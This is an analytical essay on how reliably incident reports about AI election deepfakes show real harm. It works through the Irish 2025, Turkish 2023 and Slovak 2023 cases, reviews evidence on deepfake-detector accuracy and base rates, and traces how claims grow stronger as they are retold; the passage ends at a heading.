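# How far AI incident reports about elections can be trusted as evidence of harm

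## What a report of AI election manipulation claims

Reports of AI election manipulation are published accounts of someone using artificial intelligence to deceive voters or distort an election. Most concern generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of data and produces new text, images, audio or video. Six weeks before the 2024 US election, more than half of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information. Some observers later called 2024 the AI election that never happened. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, thought both the alarm and that verdict were hasty because researchers had too little data to support either.

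AI material is now an ordinary part of American campaigning. Spending on promoting AI-generated adverts rose more than 3,000-fold between the 2024 cycle and the 2026 midterms, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. A report of harm therefore has to establish much more than that AI appeared in a campaign.

### One video, five claims

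On 22 October 2025, two days before Ireland's presidential election, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, added *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025) to its AI Incidents Monitor, a public database. The entry's three-sentence summary is labelled "AI generated". According to the summary, an AI-made video styled as a news broadcast falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, the video spread widely and misled voters, Connolly complained to regulators, and the platforms removed the video after many people had seen it.

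Those few lines contain five claims: that the content circulated, that AI made it, that it misled people, that a known number of people saw it, and that it changed something that matters. A full report of harm needs all five, and the evidence for them in the Irish case is very uneven.

The video certainly circulated. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) described an imitation newsreader from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, announcing Connolly's withdrawal. An imitation Connolly confirmed it "with great regret", and an imitation correspondent said that Friday's vote was off and that her rival Heather Humphreys would win automatically. Meta, which owns Facebook, confirmed that it had removed the account responsible. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's electoral commission, told a parliamentary committee that his office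 caught the video within minutes, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, but it stayed up for almost 12 hours.

The evidence that AI was used is about as good. The account called itself "RTÉ News AI", and RTÉ's technology correspondent found the presenters' lip movements "not great", though Connolly looked "pretty realistic", according to The National's *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (2025). The video was a deepfake, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

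The claim that the video misled people has weaker support. RTÉ cited experts who thought that such videos "could easily fool voters", but this was a judgement about the videos, and nobody had yet found out how many voters they fooled. The foreword to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Coimisiún Toghcháin, the electoral commission, more accurately mentions an "AI-based attempt to mislead voters", since the evidence shows only an attempt.

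Reports differ on how widely the clip was seen. The Irish Times gave almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* put the views in the tens of thousands on both Facebook and X. An Irish Independent headline, linked in the OECD entry, gives 160,000 views, apparently for several videos together. The entry's note on an article from the technology site Engadget gives the nearly 30,000 views as shares, about 150 times the number of shares the Irish Times reported. None of these figures is a count of people, since one person can watch a clip several times. Some viewers will also have watched it only after the news reported that it was fake.

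Connolly had led Humphreys by 38 percent to 20 in a poll published the week before. She won with 63.4 percent of first preferences to Humphreys's 29.5, and turnout rose from 43.9 percent in 2018 to 45.8, according to International IDEA's *Ireland* (2025). The video did not cost her the presidency, but the totals cannot show whether it kept a few hundred people at home.

Other cases support only part of a claim of AI election manipulation. The Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide* reports that during the same Irish campaign, a genuine clip from 2021 circulated out of context as proof of fraud, and somebody cited it in a report to the police. The clip misled at least one person, but AI had no part in it. It was a cheapfake, which is misleading media made without AI, for instance by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage.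 People can also use AI to make content that deceives nobody. Brennen and colleagues' archive of AI use in American politics includes Donald Trump's largely satirical AI images, and most of the material in it was not meant to deceive.

Deception can also occur without a known audience. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that Iranian operatives had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories, so the operation had fooled editors. But the number of stories does not measure how many readers finished one, let alone believed it. Even a large audience would not guarantee an effect, since people often scroll past political messages.

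### Incidents and hazards

Whether an event of this kind belongs in a database depends on what counts as harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
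- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of the same harms, so near misses count as hazards. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short companion piece, distinguishes hazards from incidents by whether the harm is potential or has materialised.

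Harm to elections fits more than one category in this scheme. Countries that treat voting as critical infrastructure can file damage to it there, and others can file it under harm to communities. Perset and Aranda also count disinformation and damage to a person's reputation as breaches of fundamental rights. If false content can itself breach rights, the Irish video may have qualified as an incident as soon as it was online, whether or not any voter believed it. The incident label can therefore be correct under the definition without being evidence that any vote changed.

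Definitions also differ between collections. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database's editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident. A case that the OECD would class as a hazard can therefore be an incident in that database.

### Who produces the reports

The people who write these reports have different kinds of evidence. Fact-checkers compare a message with the record, so they are strongest on whether it is false. For PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) examined AI adverts against a Texas Senate candidate in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, where the maker was known to be a conservative nonprofit. Newsrooms usually have the content and a view count. Governments and election regulators can order monitoring and call in the police. AI companies can inspect what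 their own users typed, which gives them excellent evidence that their tool produced a text but much weaker evidence of what happened to it next. Database editors, and the software some of them use, mostly work from what the others have already published. Academic researchers and volunteer election observers add some cases, though sometimes only a few. Brennen and colleagues searched Meta's and Google's advert libraries by hand, asked political consultants for examples, and found 71 cases.

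### Six kinds of harm

Many of these reports use the phrase "harm to democracy", which can mean at least six things: a changed election result, changed beliefs, lower turnout, harm to the person depicted, lost trust, or burdens on election officials.

Showing that AI manipulation changed an election result requires the winning margin, the number of voters reached, and the share of them who switched or stayed at home because of what they saw. Officials sometimes predict an effect without giving any of these figures. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, cited the Connolly video at a conference in October 2026 and predicted that the same thing in a British election "will move a significant amount of votes". He may be right, but in the only election where this had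 happened, the candidate the video impersonated won in a landslide. *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, the National Democratic Institute's guide for election observers, reports that the institute's staff had not yet seen a systematic AI operation that influenced an outcome.

A win for the target is also weak evidence that deepfakes did no harm. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the 2026 midterms, won his Texas Senate seat, and the headline of Javaid (2026) states a general conclusion: *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Talarico's win shows that the fakes did not defeat him, but they may still have reduced his margin.

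Showing that a message changed people's beliefs requires comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not, as experiments do. Newspaper reports of viral videos do not contain such a comparison.

The obvious aim of a false announcement that an election is off is to lower turnout, so it matters a great deal which voters hear it. In January 2024, robocalls with a fake Joe Biden voice urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary, and the calls went largely to likely Biden supporters. The Irish deepfake video of Catherine Connolly was not known to be targeted in this way, and an Irish Examiner analysis, *Who's behind the Catherine Connolly deepfake video, and why?* (2025), found it hard to see which candidate the video would have helped.

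A survey of people who did not vote is the right evidence for this harm, and Ireland has one. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) surveyed 1,312 people in three waves before and after polling day. Of these, 387 had not voted. The most common reasons they picked from a list were being away from home (24 percent) and not knowing whom to vote for (20 percent). A belief that the vote was cancelled is not in the top five. But 9 percent picked the fifth reason, work, so a less common reason could be missing from the top five, and respondents could pick only what the list offered. The survey makes a large effect on turnout unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

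Injury to the person depicted, by contrast, does not require that any voter be fooled. The main evidence for it is the content itself and the person's own account of the consequences. Sometimes the content injures someone other than the person depicted. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled that Facebook should take down a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees.

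Measuring a loss of trust requires asking the public the same questions repeatedly over years. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters who see enough fakes will begin to doubt what is real. The Irish survey found a drop on some measures of confidence in elections since November 2024, though 84 percent still agreed that elections follow the law. It would be rash to blame the drop on a fake video, since in the same contest 69 percent were unhappy with the choice of candidates and 12 percent of the votes cast were invalid.

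The extra work for election officials can be documented in staff hours and budgets. The British regulator ran about three million posts through an AI system during the local elections of May 2026. The system flagged 147. Staff read them all and found ten that were "really quite misleading", enough to refer to the platforms or the police. Rangarajan conceded that those ten had no giant effect, but finding them still took staff time. Bode and Groome write in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that American election officials lack the resources and the lines of communication with AI companies that such work requires.

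### How far a report should move a reader

A report is evidence of harm only if it is more likely to appear when the harm occurred than when it did not. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and the higher it is, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the deepfakes that circulate before elections do harm, meaning they change something that matters. Out of 1,000 deepfakes, 50 do harm and 950 do not. Suppose also that editors run a story like "fake video of candidate goes viral, candidate outraged" 90 percent of the time, whether or not any voter was affected. The story then appears for 45 of the harmful videos and 855 of the harmless ones. Of the 900 videos with a story, 45 did harm, which is still 5 percent, so a reader who sees the story learns nothing about whether the video did harm.

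Compare a report that is three times likelier after real harm, say one that appears for 60 percent of the harmful videos and 20 percent of the harmless ones. That gives 30 reports of the first sort and 190 of the second, and 30 out of 220 is about 14 percent. The same answer comes from multiplying odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/19) × 3 = 3/19

Odds of 3 to 19 are a probability of 3/22, again about 14 percent. So a report can be some evidence of harm and still leave harm improbable. To raise the probability to one half, a report would have to be 19 times as likely when harm occurred as when it didn't.

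The OECD entry's stated ground for finding "actual impact" is that the fake Connolly video was public and had prompted a formal complaint. Both would have been true even if no viewer had believed the video, because candidates complain about fakes that impersonate them regardless of who believes them. The entry therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one as evidence of changed votes, though it is very strong evidence that the video circulated, since it would hardly exist otherwise. Because the ratio depends on the claim as well as the report, a report that deserves full trust on circulation may deserve none on votes.

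Additional reports strengthen the evidence only if they are independent. The OECD entry lists more than two dozen articles about the Irish fakes. Two independent reports of the stronger kind, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise a probability of 5 percent to about 32 percent, because their ratios multiply to nine. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at about 14 percent, the same as after one report.

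## Deciding whether AI was involved

An AI attribution is the judgement that somebody made or altered a piece of content with AI. Who did it is a separate question. The attribution was easy for the fake Connolly broadcast, because the account that posted it called itself "RTÉ News AI", but most cases are harder. An attribution can rest on the maker's admission, a disclaimer, the original footage, an expert's opinion, a detection tool's score, or the word of the person depicted, and any of these can mislead.

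### Admissions, originals and expert opinion

A maker's admission is among the best evidence that AI was involved, since makers know what software they used. But anyone who set out to deceive voters has good reason to keep quiet, so admissions will tend to come from hobbyists and satirists. A collection of admitted fakes therefore looks more innocent than fakes in general.

Disclaimers have the same bias, and they can also be removed. In September 2023 a video spread on X in which Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, appeared to quit the presidential race. Tuquero (2023), in *How a deepfake video of Ron DeSantis dropping out went viral*, traced it to an account that had made clear it was manipulated. Another account then shared it without the disclosure and called it "breaking news". Watermarks hidden in the file are not much more reliable. Commercial video services mark their output, but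 the output of open models, which anyone can download and run at home, need not be marked. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, note that users can strip the watermark from one open image generator by editing a single line of code. A missing label is therefore no evidence that a clip is genuine.

If a fact-checker finds the footage that a forger started from, anyone can compare it with the clip and see what changed. This is excellent evidence that the clip is false, but weaker evidence of whether AI was involved. Joining two old videos takes only ordinary editing software, whereas putting new lip movements on an old speech almost certainly takes AI. If a search finds no original, the clip may be wholly synthetic, or it may be genuine footage that nobody else published.

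News reports seldom show how experts reach a verdict, but Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the process in detail in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected media that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, largely through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection site that journalists used. Seven analysts then looked for the original source, consulted fact-checkers, compared mouth movements with the sound and searched for impossible anatomy. When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the labels, the two verdicts differed on 6.6 percent of videos, 7.9 percent of audio and 9 percent of images. Most of these differences were over whether there was enough evidence for any verdict. One person called an item real and the other called it fake for 2.1 percent of videos, 0.6 percent of audio and no images.

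Careful experts are fairly consistent, but some of their consistency comes from shared rules of thumb. The team counted face-swaps made after 2023 as AI because research suggested that most recent ones were. Audio was the hardest to judge because listeners cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a skilled impressionist. When no source settled the matter, the analysts called a recording fake only if it had audible oddities and at least two commercial detection tools flagged it. An expert's judgment of a recording may therefore already rely on detection tools, so a reporter who cites both has less evidence than it seems.

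The people depicted in a clip usually know better than anyone else whether they said the words, but they also gain the most from a denial. Even a candidate who honestly and correctly says a clip is fake can be wrong that AI made it, because candidates do not know how the clip was made.

### How detectors perform on real political media

Detection tools score how likely it is that AI made a file, and fact-checkers quote these scores. When DW, the German public broadcaster, examined a video claiming that fuel in Germany would cost €3 a litre, it reported glitches in the voice-over and a 69.6 percent likelihood of AI from a tool called Hive. That figure is a reliable probability only if the tool's scores have been accurate on similar material.

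Researchers usually summarise that record with a number called AUC, the area under a curve that plots fakes caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Many detectors have an AUC close to 1, a perfect score, on laboratory test sets. Chandra and colleagues ran nine open-source detectors on their collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, and calculated that AUC fell by 45 to 50 percent, depending on the medium. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, slightly worse than chance. Commercial tools did better, and the best correctly classified about 78 percent of videos, 82 percent of images and 89 percent of audio recordings. The audio figure is inflated because commercial detectors had helped to label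 some of the recordings. The collection is also harder to classify than a random sample of the internet, since people sent in items they could not judge themselves.

Better tuning can close some of the gap between open and commercial tools. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) showed that better settings raised a simple open-source method's score on the images from 63 to 81 percent.

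The most relevant test for elections is *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used only political media that had circulated on social platforms. The sample was 232 images and 173 videos, mostly American. No academic or government detector exceeded an AUC of 0.75. The commercial tool Reality Defender was right on 93.5 percent of the images, but three commercial tools were right on only 77, 75 and 45 percent of the videos. Someone who called every video fake would have scored 81.5 percent, because 141 of the 173 were fake.

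Accuracy scores alone don't show which kind of error each tool made. The published rates imply that AI or Not, which scored 75 percent, caught 117 of the 141 fakes but also called 19 of the 32 genuine videos fake. Hive, which scored 45 percent, passed 93 fakes as real and wrongly flagged only three genuine videos, although Lin and colleagues' commentary describes the reverse pattern. Lin and colleagues also labelled cheapfakes, memes and Photoshopped pictures as "fake". A tool that correctly found no AI in a crude edit was therefore marked wrong, so the scores somewhat understate how well these tools recognise AI.

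Those tests date from September 2025, and video generators have improved since. Cakiroglu and colleagues made 10,800 clips of invented politicians with eight open generators and compared them with 2,632 genuine clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. Six published research detectors, none of them commercial, had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.78, while the team's own detector, Tau-Anchor, reached 0.94. At a setting meant to flag 5 percent of genuine clips by mistake, the published detectors flagged 10.6 to 15.1 percent, and 15.9 to 25.9 percent of footage from the US State Department. On a separate collection of 71 real official statements and 213 fakes, Tau-Anchor's AUC was only 0.715, and none of the published detectors exceeded 0.46.

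Findings differ on how much lower file quality affects detectors. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple reductions in quality defeated most open-source tools. Lin and colleagues found that extra blurring and compression made little difference, probably because social platforms had already compressed the files they tested.

### What a flag is worth

On the CivicBench clips, the detector Tau-Anchor detected 77.9 percent of the AI-made ones at a setting that wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones. Suppose a newsroom runs it at that setting on 10,000 political clips, 100 of them AI-made. At the same rates, it would flag about 78 of the AI-made clips and 495 of the genuine ones, so about 86 percent of its flags would be wrong.

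The result depends heavily on how common AI-made clips are:

| AI-made clips in 10,000 | AI-made clips flagged | Other clips flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 78 | 495 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 779 | 450 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 3,895 | 250 | 6% |

A flag has the same likelihood ratio in every row, 0.779 / 0.05, or about 15.6, so only the starting odds differ. Half of all flags are wrong when roughly 6 percent of the clips are AI-made. The 5 percent false-alarm rate is generous to the detector, since the published detectors wrongly flagged 10.6 to 15.1 percent of genuine clips. At those rates, a detector that caught just as many fakes would be wrong in 93 to 95 percent of its flags when 1 percent of clips are AI-made.

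The strength of a detector's flag as evidence depends on the share of tested clips that are AI-generated. That share is likely to be much higher for a fact-checker who tests only clips that already look odd than for a platform that scans every upload, so the same flag is much stronger evidence for the fact-checker. A report that "a detector flagged the video" is therefore hard to weigh unless it also explains why someone tested the video. Running a second detector helps less than one might hope, because tools trained on similar data are likely to misclassify the same clips.

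### Turkey's 2023 presidential election

Turkey held the first round of its presidential election on 14 May 2023. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's main challenger was Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the candidate of a six-party opposition alliance. Muharrem İnce, a smaller candidate, withdrew on 11 May after the release of a "purported sex tape", as The Guardian's *Turkish presidential candidate quits race after release of alleged sex tape* (2023) described it.

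The AI Incident Database covers Turkey's whole 2023 presidential campaign in one entry, *Incident 544*, with 22 press reports attached. This makes it a composite report, meaning an article or database entry that combines many cases or a general trend into one item. An older copy of the entry is titled "Deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the 2023 presidential elections of Turkey". The current title is more careful, with the phrase "Alleged Use of Purportedly AI-Generated and Manipulated Media", but the entry still describes the incidents as reportedly misleading voters and altering "the electoral field". The cases have to be examined separately to judge how much AI was involved.

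One video from the campaign was certainly made with AI. It appeared about two weeks before the vote and seemed to show Kılıçdaroğlu giving his candidacy speech in perfect English. *AI deepfakes and disinformation loom over Turkey's election* (Euronews, 2023) reports that its creator, a Twitter user with 11 followers, said openly that the voice came from AI and that the video was an experiment. The first post carried a disclaimer, but copies went viral without that context, much as the DeSantis video did. So the best-documented use of AI in the campaign was not meant to fool anyone, and it mostly won Kılıçdaroğlu admirers.

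The most damaging video needed no AI. On 7 May Erdoğan showed an Istanbul rally a clip in which Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign advert cut to Murat Karayılan, a leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey, the United States and the European Union class as terrorist. Ünker and Sparrow (2023) traced both halves for DW in *Fact check*. The first came from about 37 seconds into the real advert, which next shows two women leaving a building. The second came from a video that a Kurdish news agency had published in August 2021. Somebody had joined the two, and Ünker and Sparrow concluded that the result did not appear to be a deepfake, although several Turkish media outlets and Euronews called it one. Erdoğan replied that it did not matter whether the video was manipulated, because the claim in it was true.

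In Wired's *Deepfakes, Cheapfakes, and Twitter Censorship Mar Turkey's Elections* (2023), a Turkish media researcher said the clip had drawn tens of millions of views, with help from pro-government trolls and bots. As evidence of election manipulation, it is about as good as such cases get, but it belongs in a list of cheapfakes.

Teyit, Turkey's largest independent fact-checking group, thought the clip was typical. Euronews wrote that many of the 150-odd election claims Teyit had debunked were deepfakes. But Teyit wrote in its own report, *The State of Information Disorder* (2023), that its team had come across cheapfakes rather than deepfakes, and it titled the relevant chapter "not quite deep, but cheap". Its most common label, on 49 of 151 fact-checks, was "false connection", which covers, for example, a real photograph attached to the wrong event. "Manipulation" came next with 46, including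 crude composites of Kılıçdaroğlu with the PKK's founder, Abdullah Öcalan. Teyit had itself exposed the AI voice in the English speech, so its remark about deepfakes was a little too sweeping, but it described the campaign much more accurately than the headlines did.

İnce's tape made the case famous, and the AI attribution rests on his word. As he left the race, he said, "They put my face on a video taken from an Israeli porn website." If he described it correctly, AI is a fair guess, since most face-swaps of that period used it. His claim was unusually easy to test, because finding the original clip on that website would have confirmed it. Euronews and Wired report the claim without citing such a clip or any forensic examination. Teyit published eight fact-checks connected with İnce's exit, on matters such as a forged receipt for 10 million lira and fake accounts announcing resignations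 from his party. None covers the tape, possibly because Teyit takes up only claims that it can test against open sources.

The police investigation does not establish whether AI was involved. Turkish Minute described the smear material as pictures and phone conversations purportedly showing an affair, and reported 13 people in custody on the eve of the vote. The number soon rose to 17. Hürriyet Daily News' *Three arrested over fake İnce videotape* called the tape fake without qualification, but the suspected offences it listed include both forgery of documents and illegal seizure of personal data. Forgery suggests invented material, though it could refer to the receipt, while seized data suggests that some of the material was real.

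Accounts of who made the tape are no more certain. *17 suspects detained over fake İnce videotape*, from Hürriyet Daily News, reports that İnce blamed the movement that Turkey holds responsible for the 2016 coup attempt. Wired reports that he blamed Russia, but other press reports attribute that accusation to Kılıçdaroğlu, and the Kremlin denied it. Even so, the database entry lists "Government of Russia-aligned actors" among the alleged deployers.

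It is also unclear whether the tape drove İnce out of the race. He had been under pressure for months to step aside for Kılıçdaroğlu, and he spoke of 45 days of slander, not of one video. He still received 0.43 percent of the vote after he withdrew, according to DFRLab's *A snapshot of Turkey's information environment prior to the presidential election* (2023). The day after the first round, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Turkey's deepfake-influenced election spells trouble* that historians would remember the vote above all for "tech-powered disinformation". On the evidence, the only part of that disinformation proven to involve AI was a voice experiment that did not harm its subject.

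### Genuine material dismissed as AI

A false claim that evidence is AI-generated also distorts the record, and it can protect a guilty politician. The liar's dividend is the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Such a claim is hard to spot from outside, as İnce's case shows, because an honest victim of a face-swap and a liar caught on camera would say the same thing.

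In five preregistered survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work. Of the participants, 11,820 read about real scandals involving four American politicians, and 3,467 learned about them through video. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to see no response from the politician, an apology (in the text experiments only), or a false claim that the story was misinformation. The false claim either played on uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more, or accused opponents of a smear to rally the politician's own side.

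When a scandal was described in text, politicians who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised, even among voters of the other party. In one of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated this gain. The gain mostly disappeared when the scandal was shown on video, which the researchers explain by saying that people find it harder to doubt what they have watched. EGAP's *Brief 85*, a summary from a research network, also reports that the effect is mostly limited to scandals described in text.

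Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) read the video results as inconclusive. Pleading uncertainty worked no better than silence, but there were some signs that the rallying version worked even against footage. They also point out that the explanation assumes people believe what they see. That assumption was safer when few people had watched a convincing AI video, and Schiff and colleagues' results are now more than two years old. The experiments, which measured survey responses to hypothetical denials, are good evidence that a denial can protect a politician's support, but they were not designed to find out how often politicians try it.

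During the Turkish campaign, a claim spread that photographs of a rally in İzmir by Erdoğan's party were fabricated. Teyit rated the claim false, and the article became its fourth most-read election fact-check, with 35,997 views. The claim alleged fabrication in general, not AI in particular, and it was used to belittle a rival's crowd rather than to escape a scandal. A clearer example of someone dismissing real footage as AI comes from outside an election. In 2025 Donald Trump called a video from the White House AI-generated after his own staff had said it was real.

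A politician who denies that a genuine clip is real can cite a detector's result as support. The published detectors that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested each wrongly flagged at least 10.6 percent of genuine clips. If six tools each had that lowest error rate and their errors were independent, about half of all genuine clips would get at least one flag, and a politician could publish only that result. The share would be lower if the tools tended to make the same errors. A politician could also alter a clip to trigger a flag. When Cakiroglu and colleagues deliberately changed the brightness of each pixel in genuine footage by at most one step out of 255, which is too little to see, four of the six published detectors flagged nearly every genuine clip as fake.

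## What happens to a claim as it is repeated: Slovakia 2023

Slovakia elected a new parliament on 30 September 2023. The two leading parties were Progressive Slovakia, a liberal, pro-European party led by Michal Šimečka, and Smer, led by Robert Fico, a former prime minister who promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Two days before the vote, a recording spread online in which Šimečka and Monika Tódová, a journalist at Denník N, seemed to plan how to rig the result, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Fico won, and a week later a British newspaper asked in a headline whether deepfakes had swung the election. By late November, with no better evidence, a magazine was stating that a deepfake had swung it.

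### What happened on 28 September

*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), an investigation for the Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak, a Slovak newsroom, is the fullest reconstruction. The recording was a video with a still picture of the two speakers, poor sound and subtitles. According to its metadata, the file was created after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his public Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha". The video cannot be traced further back because outsiders cannot see who owns such an account or where its material came from. At about 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted the video on his two personal Facebook accounts.

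AFP, the French news agency that checks facts for Facebook's owner, Meta, began work at 3:45 p.m. and published its verdict shortly before 10 p.m. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, knew of no reliable and affordable tool for detecting AI-made audio, so he consulted experts and picked out passages with unnatural intonation. ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) reports that AFP's team acknowledged that no tool could give a certain answer, but found several anomalies and unnatural voices. Both speakers denied that the conversation had taken place.

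That was a sound basis for calling the conversation invented and a fair one for saying that AI had produced the voices, but it did not show who made the recording or how. The data analyst Josef Šlerka could not tell whether someone had used AI to dub an existing performance or had trained a model on the two voices. The police have since shelved the case twice, and prosecutors have reopened it each time, according to *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, an article from CEDMO, a Central European network of disinformation researchers.

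Other AI audio also circulated during the campaign. A few days before this recording, a clip appeared in which Šimečka seemed to promise to double the price of beer. The Slovak fact-checking organisation Demagog traced it to an anonymous Instagram account, called experts and tried an AI speech classifier before labelling it as altered. The far-right party Republika also posted videos with imitations of Šimečka and of the president, Zuzana Čaputová. The videos were 20 seconds long, and their disclaimer appeared only after 15 seconds.

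Slovak law bans campaigning for 48 hours before a vote. In the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election*, the editors wrote that this limited the replies to the vote-rigging clip, "maximizing the impact of this disinformation". The ban weakened the rebuttal but did not prevent it. Šimečka and Denník N denounced the recording at once, the police warned of AI fakes within an hour of Marček's posts, and AFP published its article less than ten hours after Harabin's. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), the police warning was vague because officials could not discuss the recording in detail during the ban.

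Kőváry Sólymos reports 13,000 views on Harabin's channel, more than 100,000 on Facebook and another 30,000 for one Instagram post, or about 143,000 views in a country of 5.5 million people. This is a minimum for views, since the video also spread by chain email and in closed groups, but not for people, since one person can watch more than once. The Dial and CEDMO reported Barca's 100,000 Facebook views as 100,000 people. Two experts put the audience in the hundreds of thousands: Tomáš Kriššák, who works for a company that tracks disinformation, and Daniel Milo, who then ran the Interior Ministry's centre against hybrid threats. They may be right, but the articles quoting them give no count.

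### From "circulated" to "swung"

Before the vote, journalists reported that the clips existed and were false. Bloomberg's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023), published on 29 September, described them as "spreading on social media" and relied on a report by Reset, a research group that studies technology and democracy.

The first big retelling after the vote was Wired's *Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023), published on 3 October. It drew on Demagog, a Reset analyst and a Polish fact-checker, and reported Progressive Slovakia's loss but did not attribute it to the recordings. In *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Wired and called the case "a preview" of what Russia and China would do in the United States, although Wired had not named either country as the maker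 of the recordings.

The Times published *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* on 7 October 2023. Its reporter wrote that it was "still not clear" how much the clips had influenced the result, and quoted the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, Tomáš Valášek, who thought they had not worked. The AI Incident Database attached this article and ten others to its entry, which uses the wording "may have influenced the election outcome".

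On 21 November, The Dial ran the claim without a question mark, in the subheading "a digitally altered video swung a recent national election". But in the article itself, translated from the Czech weekly Respekt, Ondřej Kundra wrote that there was "no way to definitively gauge" the effect.

After that, the claims did not get steadily stronger. In February 2024, Devine, O'Sullivan and Lyngaas of CNN wrote in *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election* that the number of votes swayed was "uncertain". They also quoted Šimečka, who thought the recording "probably had some effect", and reported that American officials saw it as a "frightening harbinger". The same month, *Not My Voice!* (2024), an academic catalogue of harms from speech generators, listed the recording as one that "adds political instability", citing Wired, which had not measured instability.

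Afifi makes a bolder claim in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*. The abstract describes the analysis as "speculative and hypothetical" for lack of data, but still asserts that AI misinformation "played a key role" in galvanising disenchanted voters. The references include Wired and CNN, neither of which had found any effect on votes. CEDMO's article, written after October 2024 by two members of Demagog, opens by calling the election Slovakia's first "to be influenced by generative artificial intelligence". This is true of the campaign, but the article's evidence does not show that AI influenced the result. That evidence consists of the size of the audience and surveys showing that 53 percent of Slovaks thought the election could be manipulated.

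The strongest wording is mostly in titles, subheadings, abstracts and opening lines, with the caveats further down, so writers who rely on the top of an article pick up the strong version. A bibliography keeps only an article's title, so the reference list of *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a paper on the EU's AI Act, includes the question in The Times' headline but not the reporter's answer.

Claims that Russia made the recording also became more certain over time. Soon after the vote, Milo saw similarities with a Russian statement issued on the same day, but said "we cannot prove a connection". In The Dial, he treated Russian authorship as a working hypothesis. By February 2024 he told CNN that he believed the recording was part of a Russian campaign, while Jānis Sārts, who heads a NATO-accredited research centre, said there was no known evidence that it originated in Russia. Two months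 later Ben Colman (2024), whose company Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, told a US Senate subcommittee as fact that Russia had tried out a deepfake campaign in "Slovenia", apparently meaning Slovakia.

Some retellings also changed the timing of the Russian statement, in which the foreign intelligence chief Sergei Naryshkin accused Washington of steering the Slovak election. The Times and The Dial both placed it after the recording, The Dial by two hours. But Kőváry Sólymos found that a Russian state news agency reported the statement at 11:43 local time, before Harabin's post, and Sārts put the gap at just over an hour. The order matters because a statement that came first could have been part of a common plan, or it could have given a Slovak forger the idea.

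### What else explains Fico's victory

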